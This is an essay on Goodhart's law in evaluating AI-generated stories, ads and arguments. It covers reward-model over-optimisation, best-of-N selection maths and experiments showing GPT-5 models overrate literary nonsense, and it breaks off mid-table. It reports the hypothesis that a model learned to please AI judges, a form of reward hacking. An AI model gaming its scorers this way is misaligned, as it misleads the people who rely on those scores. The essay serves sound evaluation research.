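# When appeal is mistaken for quality: Goodhart's law in the evaluation of creative and persuasive AI output

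## How creative and persuasive AI output is scored

People who build or buy language models and other generative AI systems need some way to tell which of the stories, jokes, advertisements, arguments and songs these systems produce are better. A story can't be checked against a right answer like a sum, or tested by running it like a program. Most evaluations therefore record appeal, which is how much a judge likes a piece, prefers it to another, clicks on it or responds to it on first encountering it. But evaluators usually want to know about quality, which may mean the opinion of experts, the truth of the piece's claims, its usefulness to a reader, or what happens after people act on it. Appeal then serves as a proxy for quality, which is hard to measure directly.

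A seller might have two descriptions of the same rain jacket. The first says it keeps out every drop of a driving storm for eight hours. The second, which is accurate, says it keeps out light rain for about an hour and weighs 300 grams. Readers who can't test the jacket may well prefer the first, and so may an AI model instructed to choose the better copy. The false description is then scored as the winner. One such mistake does little harm, but if the seller uses the score to choose among thousands of descriptions, or to train the model that writes them, the mistakes all favor bolder promises. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

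### The measures in use

The most common design is pairwise comparison, in which a judge sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. Choosing between two items takes less effort than ranking a whole set, which is one reason *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses 13,952 pairwise comparisons among 1,271 arguments on 20 debate topics.

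A larger exercise of this kind comes from advertising. Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025), in *Creativity Benchmark*, asked 678 people who work in advertising, marketing and strategy to compare ideas that 16 language models had produced for 100 brands. Each voter saw two anonymous responses in random order and could choose either, call a draw or skip. To turn the 11,012 votes into a ranking, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor *i* a strength θ and sets its chance of beating competitor *j* at

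$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

Only the difference between two models' strengths affects the predicted result. In this study, strengths ranged from −0.27 to 0.18, a gap of 0.45, so the top model would beat the bottom one in about 61% of contests. A league table doesn't show how narrow that gap is or why people voted as they did. The voters had no written criteria, and a vote for wit counts the same as a vote for fit with the brand.

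Public "arenas" run the same procedure on a website, where visitors enter a prompt, see two responses and vote. Some collect more than a single preference. In the Basque-language arena of *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), users could mark which response was better in content and which in language, or judge overall quality when neither clearly won. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image generation, treats arenas as the closest available proxy for user satisfaction. But every data point needs a human vote, so arenas are too slow for developers who want to test a new version every few hours.

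AI judges, which are language models that score or compare outputs according to written instructions, fill that gap. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) includes the instructions for one that ranks short fiction. The judge must consider interest and originality, coherence, adherence to the task, plot, creativity, freedom from clichés and "overall preference". The instructions also include a warning that longer, over-complicated stories are not necessarily better, presumably because judges tend to reward length. Length, polish, ornate wording and formatting are surface features, meaning that they can change while the substance stays the same.

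*Who can we trust?* (2026) describes a systematic positional bias in AI judges, whose verdicts shift with where a text appears in the prompt. The usual remedy is to run each pair in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts conflict, as *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* (2026) does.

A reward model scores text by predicting readers' choices instead of asking readers directly. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of outputs, train a model to predict them, and use its predictions to score new text. The model can learn to reward any feature that correlates with being chosen, even one that doesn't make the text better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length, which correlates with quality only because informative answers tend to be longer. The reward model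 may learn to reward length itself, and selecting answers by its score then produces longer answers that are no better.

Engagement counts record what people do, often in a real setting, rather than their verdicts on the output. Examples include time spent, songs streamed, goods bought, and the click-through rate, which is the number of clicks on an advertisement divided by the number of times it appeared. Studies of persuasion often use a similar measure, how far readers move on an opinion scale after reading an argument. However, people click a link before they see what it leads to, and a false argument can change opinions as easily as a sound one.

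Computed metrics need no judge. Some count the words that an output shares with a reference text. Bhat and colleagues point out that this makes little sense for a brief with many good answers, and they computed diversity instead. They had each model answer each brief ten times, converted every response into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and used the average distance between pairs of embeddings as the score. A model that recycles one idea scores low, but ten irrelevant ideas could score as high as ten good ones.

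Any of these scores can become a target, and it then influences the texts it measures. A developer can generate many outputs and keep the ones that score highest, or use the score in training so that each round makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

### Goodhart's law and proxy failure

Goodhart's law comes from central banking. Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968 as its specialist in monetary theory, a period he recounts in his memoir, *Whither Now?* (1997). His research for the Bank, published in 1970, found that the amount of money people held moved in a stable way with incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this finding as one argument for lifting direct limits on lending and steering the money supply through interest rates. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down. Banks, newly free to compete, offered such high rates on deposits that some customers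 could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it again. Such transactions pushed "broad money", the Bank's main gauge, far above the level predicted from incomes and interest rates.

The equation for a narrower measure of money still held over the same years. Goodhart also noticed that in other developed countries, the measure that broke down worst was almost always the one the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he made this into what he calls a "jocular footnote": when a government relies on an observed statistical regularity for control, the regularity will collapse. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, lists his paper as the first reference to Goodhart's law. The wording most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern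 in 1997.

Since then researchers have found the same pattern in schools, hospitals, animal courtship and machine learning. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) call it proxy failure and propose a single account of it. In their account, a "regulator" pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting "agents" according to a proxy. For pressure on the proxy to arise, the proxy must have consequences for the agents, and the system must be complex enough to allow ways of raising the proxy that do nothing for the goal.

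In the jacket example, checking the claims against a test in the rain improves a description without necessarily raising its score. Clear writing may improve both. An invented promise raises only the score, and it takes no effort. Once the score determines which descriptions are kept, invented promises accumulate. This can happen without anyone cheating, because an agent in this scheme can be entirely passive. In the paper, social media posts are agents, clicks are the proxy that selects among them, and entertainment is one possible goal.

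Proxy failure occurs when a proxy diverges from its goal because someone is selecting or optimising for the proxy. John and colleagues stress that the failure need not be complete and that the pressure towards it can be resisted. When every school inflates its grades, a higher grade may still indicate a better student. A firm whose internal targets drift too far from making money goes bankrupt, which gives its managers a reason to keep watch. Some proxies are hard to fake because they have such a direct causal tie to the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows mathematically that how far a measure fails also depends on how its errors are distributed. Even Goodhart's own example was a partial failure, since the surge in broad money in 1972 and 1973 did precede a surge in inflation. John and colleagues also concede that their central hypothesis, that greater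 complexity makes proxy and goal less likely to have the same optimum, has yet to be rigorously tested.

### Biased from the start, or worse because of optimisation

A score can mislead for two separate reasons, and much writing about AI evaluation does not distinguish them. Oliver Braganza, who co-wrote the proxy-failure paper, had already separated them in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (2022). First, any proxy is imperfect from the start. A journal has to accept or reject a study before anyone knows whether the result will replicate, and an exam can include only so many questions. Second, competition makes the proxy worse, because the people it ranks begin to aim at it.

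An AI judge that favours whichever text comes first has an initial bias, one that exists before any optimisation, and a change of procedure can largely cancel it. A judge with a mild preference for vivid wording is also biased from the start, but it may remain a fair guide as long as nobody writes to raise its scores. Among ordinary product descriptions, vividness and accuracy may even go together, since a careful copywriter tends to supply both. A model trained against that judge learns to add vividness in whatever way is easiest, and this changes the texts enough that the judge's verdicts agree with accuracy less often, even though the judge itself is the same.

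The two faults call for different evidence. An experiment in which readers prefer the longer of two equally informative answers reveals an initial bias, which indicates where optimisation is likely to push but not how far. Finding that out requires comparing how well the score agrees with quality before and after optimisation, or under weak and strong optimisation.

The Reserve Bank of Australia's *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* (1986) reports a cross-country study by Andersen, in which the measure of money that policy targeted behaved differently from untargeted measures. A general upheaval such as an oil shock would not easily explain the difference, because it should disturb both kinds of measure. The nearest equivalent in AI evaluation is to compare the judge used in training with a second judge that was not. If the first judge's scores climb while the second's stay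 flat, the likely explanation is over-optimisation, meaning that the proxy keeps rising while the real goal has stalled. The check is weaker if both judges reward the same features, since both scores will then climb together.

### What quality can mean

All of this assumes there is a goal for the proxy to diverge from. *Building less-flawed metrics* (2023) lists confusion about the goal as a separate cause of failure, alongside unsuitable data, imperfect correlation and perverse incentives. Such confusion is more likely in creative work than in most other work.

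One standard is expert judgment of craft. It suits fiction and music, where experts can notice things that casual readers and listeners miss, but the experts need a shared idea of what they are judging. Bhat and colleagues define creativity as novelty combined with appropriateness, which rules out both noise and cliché. They did not give their voters this definition, so the votes may not have followed it.

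A second standard is whether the text is true and useful to the reader. The plain jacket description is clearly better by this standard, which works for product copy and arguments about matters of fact but helps much less in judging a ghost story.

The remaining standard is whether the piece achieves its purpose, which depends on whose purpose is meant. Economists have long disagreed about whether advertising serves customers by informing them or serves sellers by changing what customers want. John and colleagues, who describe this dispute, hold that any claim of proxy failure depends on whose goal one has in mind. The false jacket description fails the buyer immediately, but it succeeds for the seller at least until customers start returning their purchases.

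Some people will object that quality in art is nothing more than what audiences prefer. On this view, if listeners love a song, it has served its purpose, and distinguishing its appeal from its quality is snobbery. Nonacs made a similar argument about biology in a published commentary on the proxy-failure paper by John and colleagues. He argued that a peahen who picks a showy mate has not mistaken show for value, because her sons will inherit the show and attract mates themselves, so beauty is itself the goal. John and colleagues agreed that beautiful signals need not signal anything except beauty. In economics, Becker and Murphy argued more bluntly in 1988 that an addict's drug-taking reflects the addict's preferences by definition. John and colleagues answer that such a definition rules out failure by assumption.

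The better reply is that even if preferences are what count, evaluators still have to decide which ones to use. Preferences differ between readers. In the advertising study, voters in Australia and Britain tended to favour DeepSeek Chat, while those in the United States favoured OpenAI's o3, which ranked lower in the other two countries, although the differences were modest. Preferences also differ over time, and behavioural economists separate "revealed" preferences, which a person's choices show, from "normative" ones, which reflect the person's own goals. For example, someone can click on a headline every day and wish they didn't. Preferences also change with information, as when the buyer who liked the vivid description stops liking it after finding out how the product performs in the rain.

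A critic who thinks quality is just audience preference must still say which audience, at what moment, and knowing what. Under most answers, a quick vote by strangers is a proxy for quality. The critic's objection still holds when the first reaction is the whole point. The writer of a throwaway joke may want only a laugh on first hearing, and then counting laughs from the intended audience measures quality almost directly. Even in that case, an AI judge's guess at whether people will laugh is a proxy.

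## Why selecting for appeal can lower quality

An imperfect score is often still worth using. An editor who picks the best-liked of 100 drafts will usually get a better draft than one who picks at random, even if readers were judging partly on polish. Whether the editor gains, and by how much, depends on a few quantities that a small model makes explicit.

### Picking the highest score

Suppose that a judge's score for a draft, P, is the sum of the draft's quality, Q, and its surface appeal, S, which covers everything else that moves the score:

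$$P = Q + S$$

Measure each as a departure from the average draft, so that all three have mean zero, and suppose that Q and S are jointly normal (they follow bell curves). The editor sees P and wants to estimate Q. With normal variables the best estimate is a fixed multiple of the score, βP. The right β leaves an error, Q − βP, that is uncorrelated with P, because otherwise the score would contain information that the estimate had missed. Setting Cov(Q − βP, P) to zero gives β = Cov(Q, P)/Var(P), and so

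$$E[Q \mid P = p] = p \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Q,P)}{\mathrm{Var}(P)}$$

If the editor picks the highest-scoring of 100 drafts, the winning score will average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, because that is the expected maximum of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution. The winner's expected quality is therefore 2.51 × Cov(Q, P)/SD(P). If quality has a standard deviation of 1, a judge who responded to quality alone would pick a draft with an average quality of 2.51.

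If surface appeal is independent of quality and also has a standard deviation of 1, Cov(Q, P) is 1 and Var(P) is 2, and the winner's expected quality drops to about 1.77. If surface appeal has a standard deviation of 2, Var(P) is 5 and the winner's expected quality is about 1.12. The editor then loses more than half of the possible gain but still gets a draft well above average.

Suppose next that surface appeal still has a standard deviation of 2 but now has a correlation of −0.6 with quality, so more attractive drafts tend to be worse. The covariance of Q and S is −1.2, which makes Cov(Q, P) equal to 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and Var(P) equal to 1 + 4 − 2.4 = 2.6. The winner's expected quality is now about −0.31, so the editor would do better by picking a draft at random.

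| SD of surface appeal | Correlation with quality | Expected quality of the top draft in 100 | Chance that the better of two drafts scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2.51 | 100% |
| 1 | 0 | 1.77 | 75% |
| 2 | +0.6 | 2.03 | 80% |
| 2 | 0 | 1.12 | 65% |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.31 | 46% |

A positive correlation between polish and quality has the opposite effect. At a correlation of +0.6, the winner's expected quality is 2.03 even though the judge is just as susceptible to surface appeal, because polish is now evidence of quality.

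The last column shows why a harmful judge could be hard to spot. In a test on pairs of drafts, it would choose the better one 46% of the time, which is easy to mistake for chance. Selecting from a large pool magnifies this slight bias toward worse drafts. The winner's expected quality is −0.19 with ten drafts and −0.40 with a thousand.

### When ornament displaces content

With these standard deviations, selection lowers quality only if the correlation is below −0.5, the point at which Cov(Q, P) becomes negative. In general, the correlation has to be below −SD(Q)/SD(S). Because no correlation can be lower than −1, this can happen only if surface appeal varies more than quality does. Selection therefore lowers quality only when the scores depend more on surface appeal than on quality and outputs with more surface appeal tend to have lower quality.

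A word limit could make ornament and content negatively correlated. In a 50-word description of a rain jacket, every phrase about driving storms takes the place of a fact about the fabric. If the drafts differed only in how they divided the 50 words, the correlation would be −1. But drafts also differ in how well they are written, and a skilled writer can be vivid and informative in the same sentence, which raises the correlation. An editor who screens out drafts that are both dull and uninformative can lower it again, because the remaining drafts will tend to be strong in one respect or the other.

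In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) treats competition for limited resources as the central problem. Neth considers a proxy that counts only some of the features that matter. When every feature uses the same limited resources, maximising the proxy drives all the ignored features to their lowest possible level, since any resources used on them could have gone to one the proxy counts.

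In one worked example, two good things, x and y, are limited by 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The true value is x + y, but the proxy is x alone. Here x can stand for vividness and y for information. A draft that starts with 3 of each has a value of 6. Maximising vividness raises x to about 4.25 and reduces y to 0, so the value falls to about 4.25. But a draft that starts with 2 of each has a value of 4, so the same process improves it.

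Neth uses this to criticise an earlier proof by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, which guarantees harm only if the ignored features can fall far enough. Neth proposes two other conditions. If the best attainable outcome includes more than the minimum of some ignored feature, maximising the proxy will miss that outcome. If losing an ignored feature altogether would be worse than the present situation, maximising the proxy will eventually be worse than doing nothing.

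The stronger condition is plausible for a model that already writes informative copy, but hard to believe for one whose drafts contain little information to begin with. Neth's results also describe only where optimisation ends up, not how soon the harm begins. Few real judges ignore content completely, and a reader who notices that a description contains no facts will mark it down, which limits how far quality can fall.

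### Rare, extreme errors

The normal model can't reproduce the pattern in which quality first rises and then falls as optimisation continues, because in that model selection either helps at every strength or harms at every strength. One way to get the pattern is to change the shape of the error distribution.

If a judge occasionally and wildly overrates a draft because of some chance phrase, a very high score can come from either an exceptional draft or an exceptional error. When exceptional errors are much more common, they account for nearly all the top scores. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a result about heavy-tailed errors, meaning errors whose extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. If such an error is independent of quality and its tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's, the expected quality of items above a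 score threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the error is independent and has a light enough tail, expected quality keeps rising without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* finds that when a score has heavy-tailed errors that follow a power law and the goal has a maximum, quality climbs at first as selection gets stricter, then drops sharply back to the average. By the paper's rough rule, a score with a 0.9 correlation with the goal, which most evaluators would be very happy with, can safely select the top 49% of candidates, but no smaller share. Safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

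The Laplace distribution, which has an exponential tail, lies between the two extremes. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies best-of-N selection, in which a system generates N outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one. As N grows, quality keeps improving if the scoring errors are normal, levels off if they are Laplace, and returns to the average if they are heavy-tailed. At N = 64, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores, so a fault confined to that 1% can determine the outcome while hardly affecting the judge's average accuracy.

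Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded score rules out this failure in training. It doesn't help an editor who picks the highest-scoring output. Gui and colleagues show that best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, and compressing them onto a scale from 1 to 10 doesn't change their order.

#### Benign, weak and strong forms

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, classify the outcomes by what happens to the goal as the score threshold rises:

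- In the benign form, the score's correlation with quality fades to zero among the top items, but expected quality still goes to its maximum.
- In the weak form, expected quality gets stuck somewhere below its maximum.
- In the strong form, expected quality falls to its minimum.

When quality and surface appeal are independent and normally distributed, the highest-scoring drafts are all good, though their scores are a poor guide to which is better. Majka and El-Mhamdi extend this result to correlated normal variables, but they assume that the goal (here, quality) varies more than the error (surface appeal). That assumption excludes the reversal at a correlation of −0.6, where surface appeal varies twice as much as quality.

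The definitions have changed between papers. *On Goodhart's law* used "strong" for any case where score and goal become negatively correlated among the top items, so a curve where quality rose and then returned to the average counted as strong. Under the 2025 definitions the same curve is weak, because average quality is not the minimum.

Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form in which the error is heavy-tailed and the largest errors tend to fall on the worst items. Expected quality then falls towards zero, its lowest possible value. It falls faster when the tail of the error is lighter, the reverse of what the independent cases would suggest. This one constructed example shows that the strong form is possible, but not that it is common.

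#### Errors that depend on quality

Selecting for high scores can cause serious trouble even without heavy-tailed errors if the size of the error depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a judge that scores very good and very bad drafts exactly but makes errors on middling ones, those within one standard deviation of the average. These errors are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. A draft whose true quality exceeds 5 turns up about once in 3.5 million, while a middling draft with a score above 5 turns up about once in 190, so the top of the ranking fills with middling drafts.

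The problem is worse when the judge's scores are most erratic for poor drafts. Gui and colleagues prove that selection can then do worse than a random pick, even with normally distributed errors. In one of their simulations, quality eventually declined even though the judge ranked 83% of pairs correctly. Something similar seems possible for product copy, because descriptions without real selling points have the most room for extravagant claims, which might delight one reader and put off another.

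#### What real reward models do

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models. Starling 7B's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model were roughly normal. Its scores for strings of random tokens were harder to interpret, and a search for extreme scores found none high enough to produce the catastrophic case. This is mildly reassuring about heavy tails. But training experiments with other reward models have still shown over-optimisation, which Kwa and colleagues suspect is due to dependence between error and quality.

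Gui and colleagues' results fit that suspicion. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, using up to 32 candidate answers per question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was at least as good as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in code generation. In three of those, including one with a Starling 7B reward model, selection did harm from the start. The spread of the top scores was a poor predictor of which combinations would fail, but checking whether the top-scoring answers were correct predicted it very well.

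So selection by a learned score usually helped, at least with 32 candidates and tasks that had checkable answers. None of the tasks was creative or persuasive writing. A reward model can detect errors in a proof from the text, but the text may contain no evidence that a claim about a jacket is false.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a much stronger conclusion from the same mathematics. Developers can't write down their true goal, so they can't know how the gap between goal and score is distributed, and therefore can't predict where further optimisation becomes harmful. The paper argues that the strong form is a plausible default for general-purpose AI and calls for a principled limit on optimisation.

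The first half of this argument is sound, because the goal for stories and advertisements is at least as hard to write down as the goal for general-purpose systems. The second half goes too far, because not knowing the shape of the errors isn't evidence that they have the worst shape. We also don't have to know the turning point in advance. Gui and colleagues chose a limit on N using half of their data, and on the other half it improved results in the code tasks that had failed. That method needs reliable quality judgments for a sample of outputs, and those are expensive for creative work.

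### Why ease of reading counts for so much

If S were random noise, selection would mostly waste effort. Surface appeal matters more when it has systematic causes that a writer or a model can learn to produce. Psychologists have studied one such cause, processing fluency, for decades. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* defines it as the subjective experience of ease or effort in mental processing.

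*Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists several things that make processing easier, including strong contrast between text and background, readable print and handwriting, clear sound, and a familiar accent. None of these affects whether a statement is true. Yet *Relative Processing Fluency* (Wänke and Hansen, 2015) reviews evidence that people like things better, and find statements more believable, when perceiving them feels easy. A common explanation, given in *Sounds easy, looks nice*, is that recognising something quickly is mildly pleasant and people attribute the pleasure to the thing itself.

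Reber and Schwarz reported the original experiment on truth in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999). They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which were easy to see, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to see. Students judged the statements true more often when the colour was easy to see.

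The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations. Repetition, which also makes a statement easier to process, has a larger effect, about 0.5 according to a meta-analysis cited in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*. It is also much better established. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* lists replications with trivia, rumours, fake news, health information and product claims, whereas *Processing of veracity cues* notes that there is little research on perceptual ease and truth.

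Some of this work is more closely related to writing style. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, a literature review, describes an experiment by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh in which people judged rhymed aphorisms more accurate than unrhymed ones. In another experiment it describes, by Song and Schwarz, people who read exercise instructions in a hard-to-read font expected the exercise to take longer and were less willing to do it.

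The evidence on liking is more mixed. In *Everything's Relative?* (Forster, Gerger and Leder, 2015), 97 people rated line drawings of high or low visual clarity. Clearer drawings felt easier to process whether or not participants saw both kinds, but participants liked them better only when they could compare the two. If the same is true of text, people comparing texts in pairs may give more weight to ease than people who read a single story or advertisement. This extrapolates a long way from line drawings and needs a direct test.

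Graf and Landwehr (2017), in *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest*, observe that some studies find people prefer art that is easy to process, while others find the opposite. They propose that liking has two components, pleasure and interest, which earlier studies had not separated. *Stimulus Complexity Can Enhance Art Appreciation* defends the same model. A judge looking for interest might therefore reward a difficult story, and a system trained on that judge's scores could learn to produce difficulty for its own sake.

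Ease can be a useful cue, too. Clear prose helps readers understand and use what they read, and a claim may be familiar because many people have checked it. This is the situation in the +0.6 row of the table. But a language model can produce fluent sentences on any subject at almost no cost, whether or not they are accurate. An AI judge may feel no ease or effort, but a reward model can still learn readers' preference for ease from their choices.

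### The size of the surface term

This argument doesn't establish how large S is in real judgments, and neither do the fluency experiments. The effect of 0.13 came from changing the colour of a one-line statement, but a story or a sales pitch differs from its rivals in dozens of surface features at once, as well as in substance.

A judge's scores alone don't show how much of their variation comes from quality and how much from surface appeal. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 2.24. Quality with a standard deviation of 1 and independent surface appeal with a standard deviation of 2 would produce the same distribution of scores as the reverse. But the highest-scoring of 100 drafts would, on average, be 1.12 standard deviations above average quality in the first case and 2.24 in the second. Distinguishing the two cases requires a separate measure of quality, or an experiment that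 changes a text's surface but not its substance.

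## Experiments that change the surface or the substance of a text

The most direct way to test a judge is to write two versions of a text that differ in one respect and compare their scores. Suppose a rain jacket's description gains three vivid adjectives while every fact stays the same. The description is no more informative, so any rise in its score comes from surface appeal. Now suppose the only change is from "one hour" to "eight hours", which makes the description false. A judge who gives it the same score either missed the error or didn't penalize it.

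Experiments that alter a text are easier to learn from than comparisons of existing texts, because an ornate description usually differs from a plain one in other ways too. But changing only one thing is difficult. Replacing "walked" with "drifted" alters the meaning and rhythm as well as the tone, and several of the experiments below changed more than the researchers intended.

### False answers in good prose

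*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2025) studied how crowd workers, experts and AI judges compared machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. If quality means truth and usefulness to the reader, this preference is a mistake, because a factual error can leave the reader believing something false, while a grammatical slip only makes them reread a sentence.

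The judges may have missed the errors, or they may have noticed them and given them little weight. Anyone can see that an answer is short, but spotting a false statement takes knowledge or effort. When Wu and Aji had judges rate several aspects of an answer separately, the AI judges became significantly better on factual accuracy and the crowd workers did not. This suggests that the AI judges could detect many of the errors all along, whereas the crowd workers probably couldn't.

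An experiment with planted flaws measures how much a flaw moves the score when it is present. Its effect on a real ranking also depends on how common it is. If a feature moves the score by *d* points and a share *p* of drafts has it, independently of everything else, it contributes

$$p(1-p)d^2$$

to the variance of the scores. A feature worth two points contributes 1 if half of all drafts have it, but only about 0.04 if one draft in 100 does. A bias that looks alarming in an experiment may therefore have little influence on the ranking of ordinary drafts.

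Selection can change that. A batch of 100 drafts has a 63% chance of including at least one with the one-in-100 feature, and that draft starts with a two-point advantage. Training on the score can then make the feature common.

Planted flaws may also be cruder than real ones. A wrong date in an otherwise correct answer is easier to catch than a statistic that is accurate but irrelevant. A judge that misses crude errors will probably miss subtle ones too, but catching crude errors doesn't prove an ability to catch subtle ones.

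### Nonsense in an impressive style

Some researchers have removed the substance altogether. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built the BABEL generator with a group of students. The program takes up to three keywords and produces a meaningless essay of grammatical sentences full of long and rare words. A commercial essay grader gave one of its essays, on privacy, 5.4 out of 6. Automated graders of that period relied heavily on features they could count, such as length and rare vocabulary. These features tend to accompany good writing in students' essays, but BABEL could produce them in essays that meant nothing.

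The Educational Testing Service, which runs the GRE, later developed a filter that flags BABEL essays. Such a filter can recognise patterns in one program's output without making the grader any better at following an argument.

Modern language models can follow arguments, which might make them much harder to fool. Christoph Heilig, a theologian at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich (LMU) who leads a research group on early Christian stories, has tested this on OpenAI's models. In LMU's *The discourse around AI has quasi-religious overtones* (2025), he complains that developers decide, with little reflection, what suits humanity as a whole. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a report by the news agency AFP in The Star, describes his experiments.

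Heilig began with three flat sentences in which a man walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He wrote increasingly far-fetched variations, using words from categories such as the body, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and had the models rate each version's literary quality out of 10. The most extreme versions were nearly meaningless, but one that included the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum" ("eschaton" is a theological term for the end of the world) scored highly.

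Heilig repeated the tests many times on models from GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4. The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with their "reasoning" features switched on. These features make a model work through a problem before it answers, so haste is an unlikely explanation.

AFP's report contains no scores or trial counts, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size. For anyone who selects stories by these ratings, an increase from 4 to 5 would matter much less than one from 4 to 9.

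It is also unclear which change raised the scores. The extreme versions use strange words, break the sentences into fragments, and replace a simple event with a series of images. *What is Good?* (2026), a study of how reasoning models rate texts from canonical literature to informal online writing, found that two models were much more sensitive to structure and voice than to vocabulary alone. If the same is true of the GPT-5 models, Heilig's nonsense may have scored well because its fragments sound like experimental prose. Two more versions could settle this, one with the odd words in ordinary sentences and one with ordinary words in fragments.

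Heilig also added nonsense to arguments and asked GPT to evaluate them. The ratings sometimes rose and sometimes fell. A lower rating is defensible, since gibberish makes an argument harder to follow, but a higher one is not, because nonsense adds no reason to accept the conclusion. Since the results were mixed, a general preference for ornate language can't be the whole explanation.

### Where the taste might come from

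Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025. It led to the hypothesis that OpenAI had optimised GPT-5 to write text that other language models would rate highly, whether or not people found it coherent. If so, this would be a clear case of over-optimisation.

The idea that GPT-5 learned to please AI judges during training remains a hypothesis. Claude, a model from the rival company Anthropic, also rated GPT-5's prose as literature, as we would expect if GPT-5 had learned to please AI judges in general. But models from different companies learn from much of the same writing, including a lot of poetry and criticism in which obscurity is admired, and they could have picked up a shared taste from it. They could also have learned it from human raters who favoured ornate samples. A better test would compare one model's writing before and after it was trained to score well with an AI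 judge. If the hypothesis is right, the later version should write more of the nonsense that AI judges overrate.

Heilig also warns that developers increasingly use AI models to judge one another's work, which could pass such effects from one version to the next. The effect persisted across the versions he tested, but they may have either inherited it or learned it from a common source in their training text.

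After the August posts, Heilig noticed GPT calling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had seen his work and modified the chatbot to recognise the phrases. The phrases, and other people's discussion of them, may instead have entered later training data. In either case, they are no longer a fair test, because a model can recognise them and still overrate new nonsense of the same kind. Goodhart's law applies to tests of judges too, so anyone repeating the experiment needs new phrases.

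### Whether people are any different

Henry Shevlin, associate director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, told AFP that nonsense of this kind can short-circuit an AI's rational judgment. But he was not sure people are very different, because almost all forms of intelligence have blind spots and biases.

In 2015 the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues asked undergraduates to rate "pseudo-profound" sentences, which websites had assembled at random from impressive words. One was "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty." The average rating was about 2.6 on a scale from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). In follow-up experiments, people found such sentences more profound than mundane statements of fact, but less profound than meaningful motivational quotations.

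This supports Shevlin up to a point. Heilig compared nonsense with a deliberately flat scene, and people too seem to rate empty grandeur above plain statement. But Pennycook's participants, on average, rated meaningful quotations higher still. For GPT, the equivalent of those quotations would be a version of the street scene written by a good novelist. If GPT preferred the nonsense to that version, it would be doing worse than Pennycook's participants, although they were rating profundity rather than literary quality. An even better test would have people and models rate the same versions.

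A literary text can be good without making much sense. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), an experiment with Czech poetry, asked readers how much sense various poems made. Among the human-written poems, modern poems averaged 1.61 and nonsense poems 1.71, not a significant difference, though readers could still tell that the nonsense poems were less serious. The modern poems may well have been good, and a judge who gave them high marks would not have been wrong just because they were hard to make sense of. High marks for Heilig's phrases are more clearly a mistake, because he chose the words to test a judge and not to express anything.

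Even if people are equally easy to fool, it may be riskier to rely on an AI judge. Shevlin thinks the effect leaves processes with little human oversight "ripe for exploitation" and gives the example of academic journals using language models to review submissions. Human reviewers have blind spots too, but these vary from person to person, whereas a trick that fools a model once will probably work on every submission that model reviews.

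### The same text under another name

Readers often judge a text partly by who they think wrote it. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, measured this by changing the author's name and leaving the text alone. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells one trivial story, about an argument on a bus, in 99 styles. They took 30 of these from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version in each style.

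Haverals and Martin showed 556 people and 13 AI models Queneau's version beside GPT-4's and asked them to pick the one that better matched the style. They randomly assigned each person to see no names, the correct names, or the two names swapped. The models judged pairs under the same three conditions.

| Labels | People choosing GPT-4's version | AI models choosing GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
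| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

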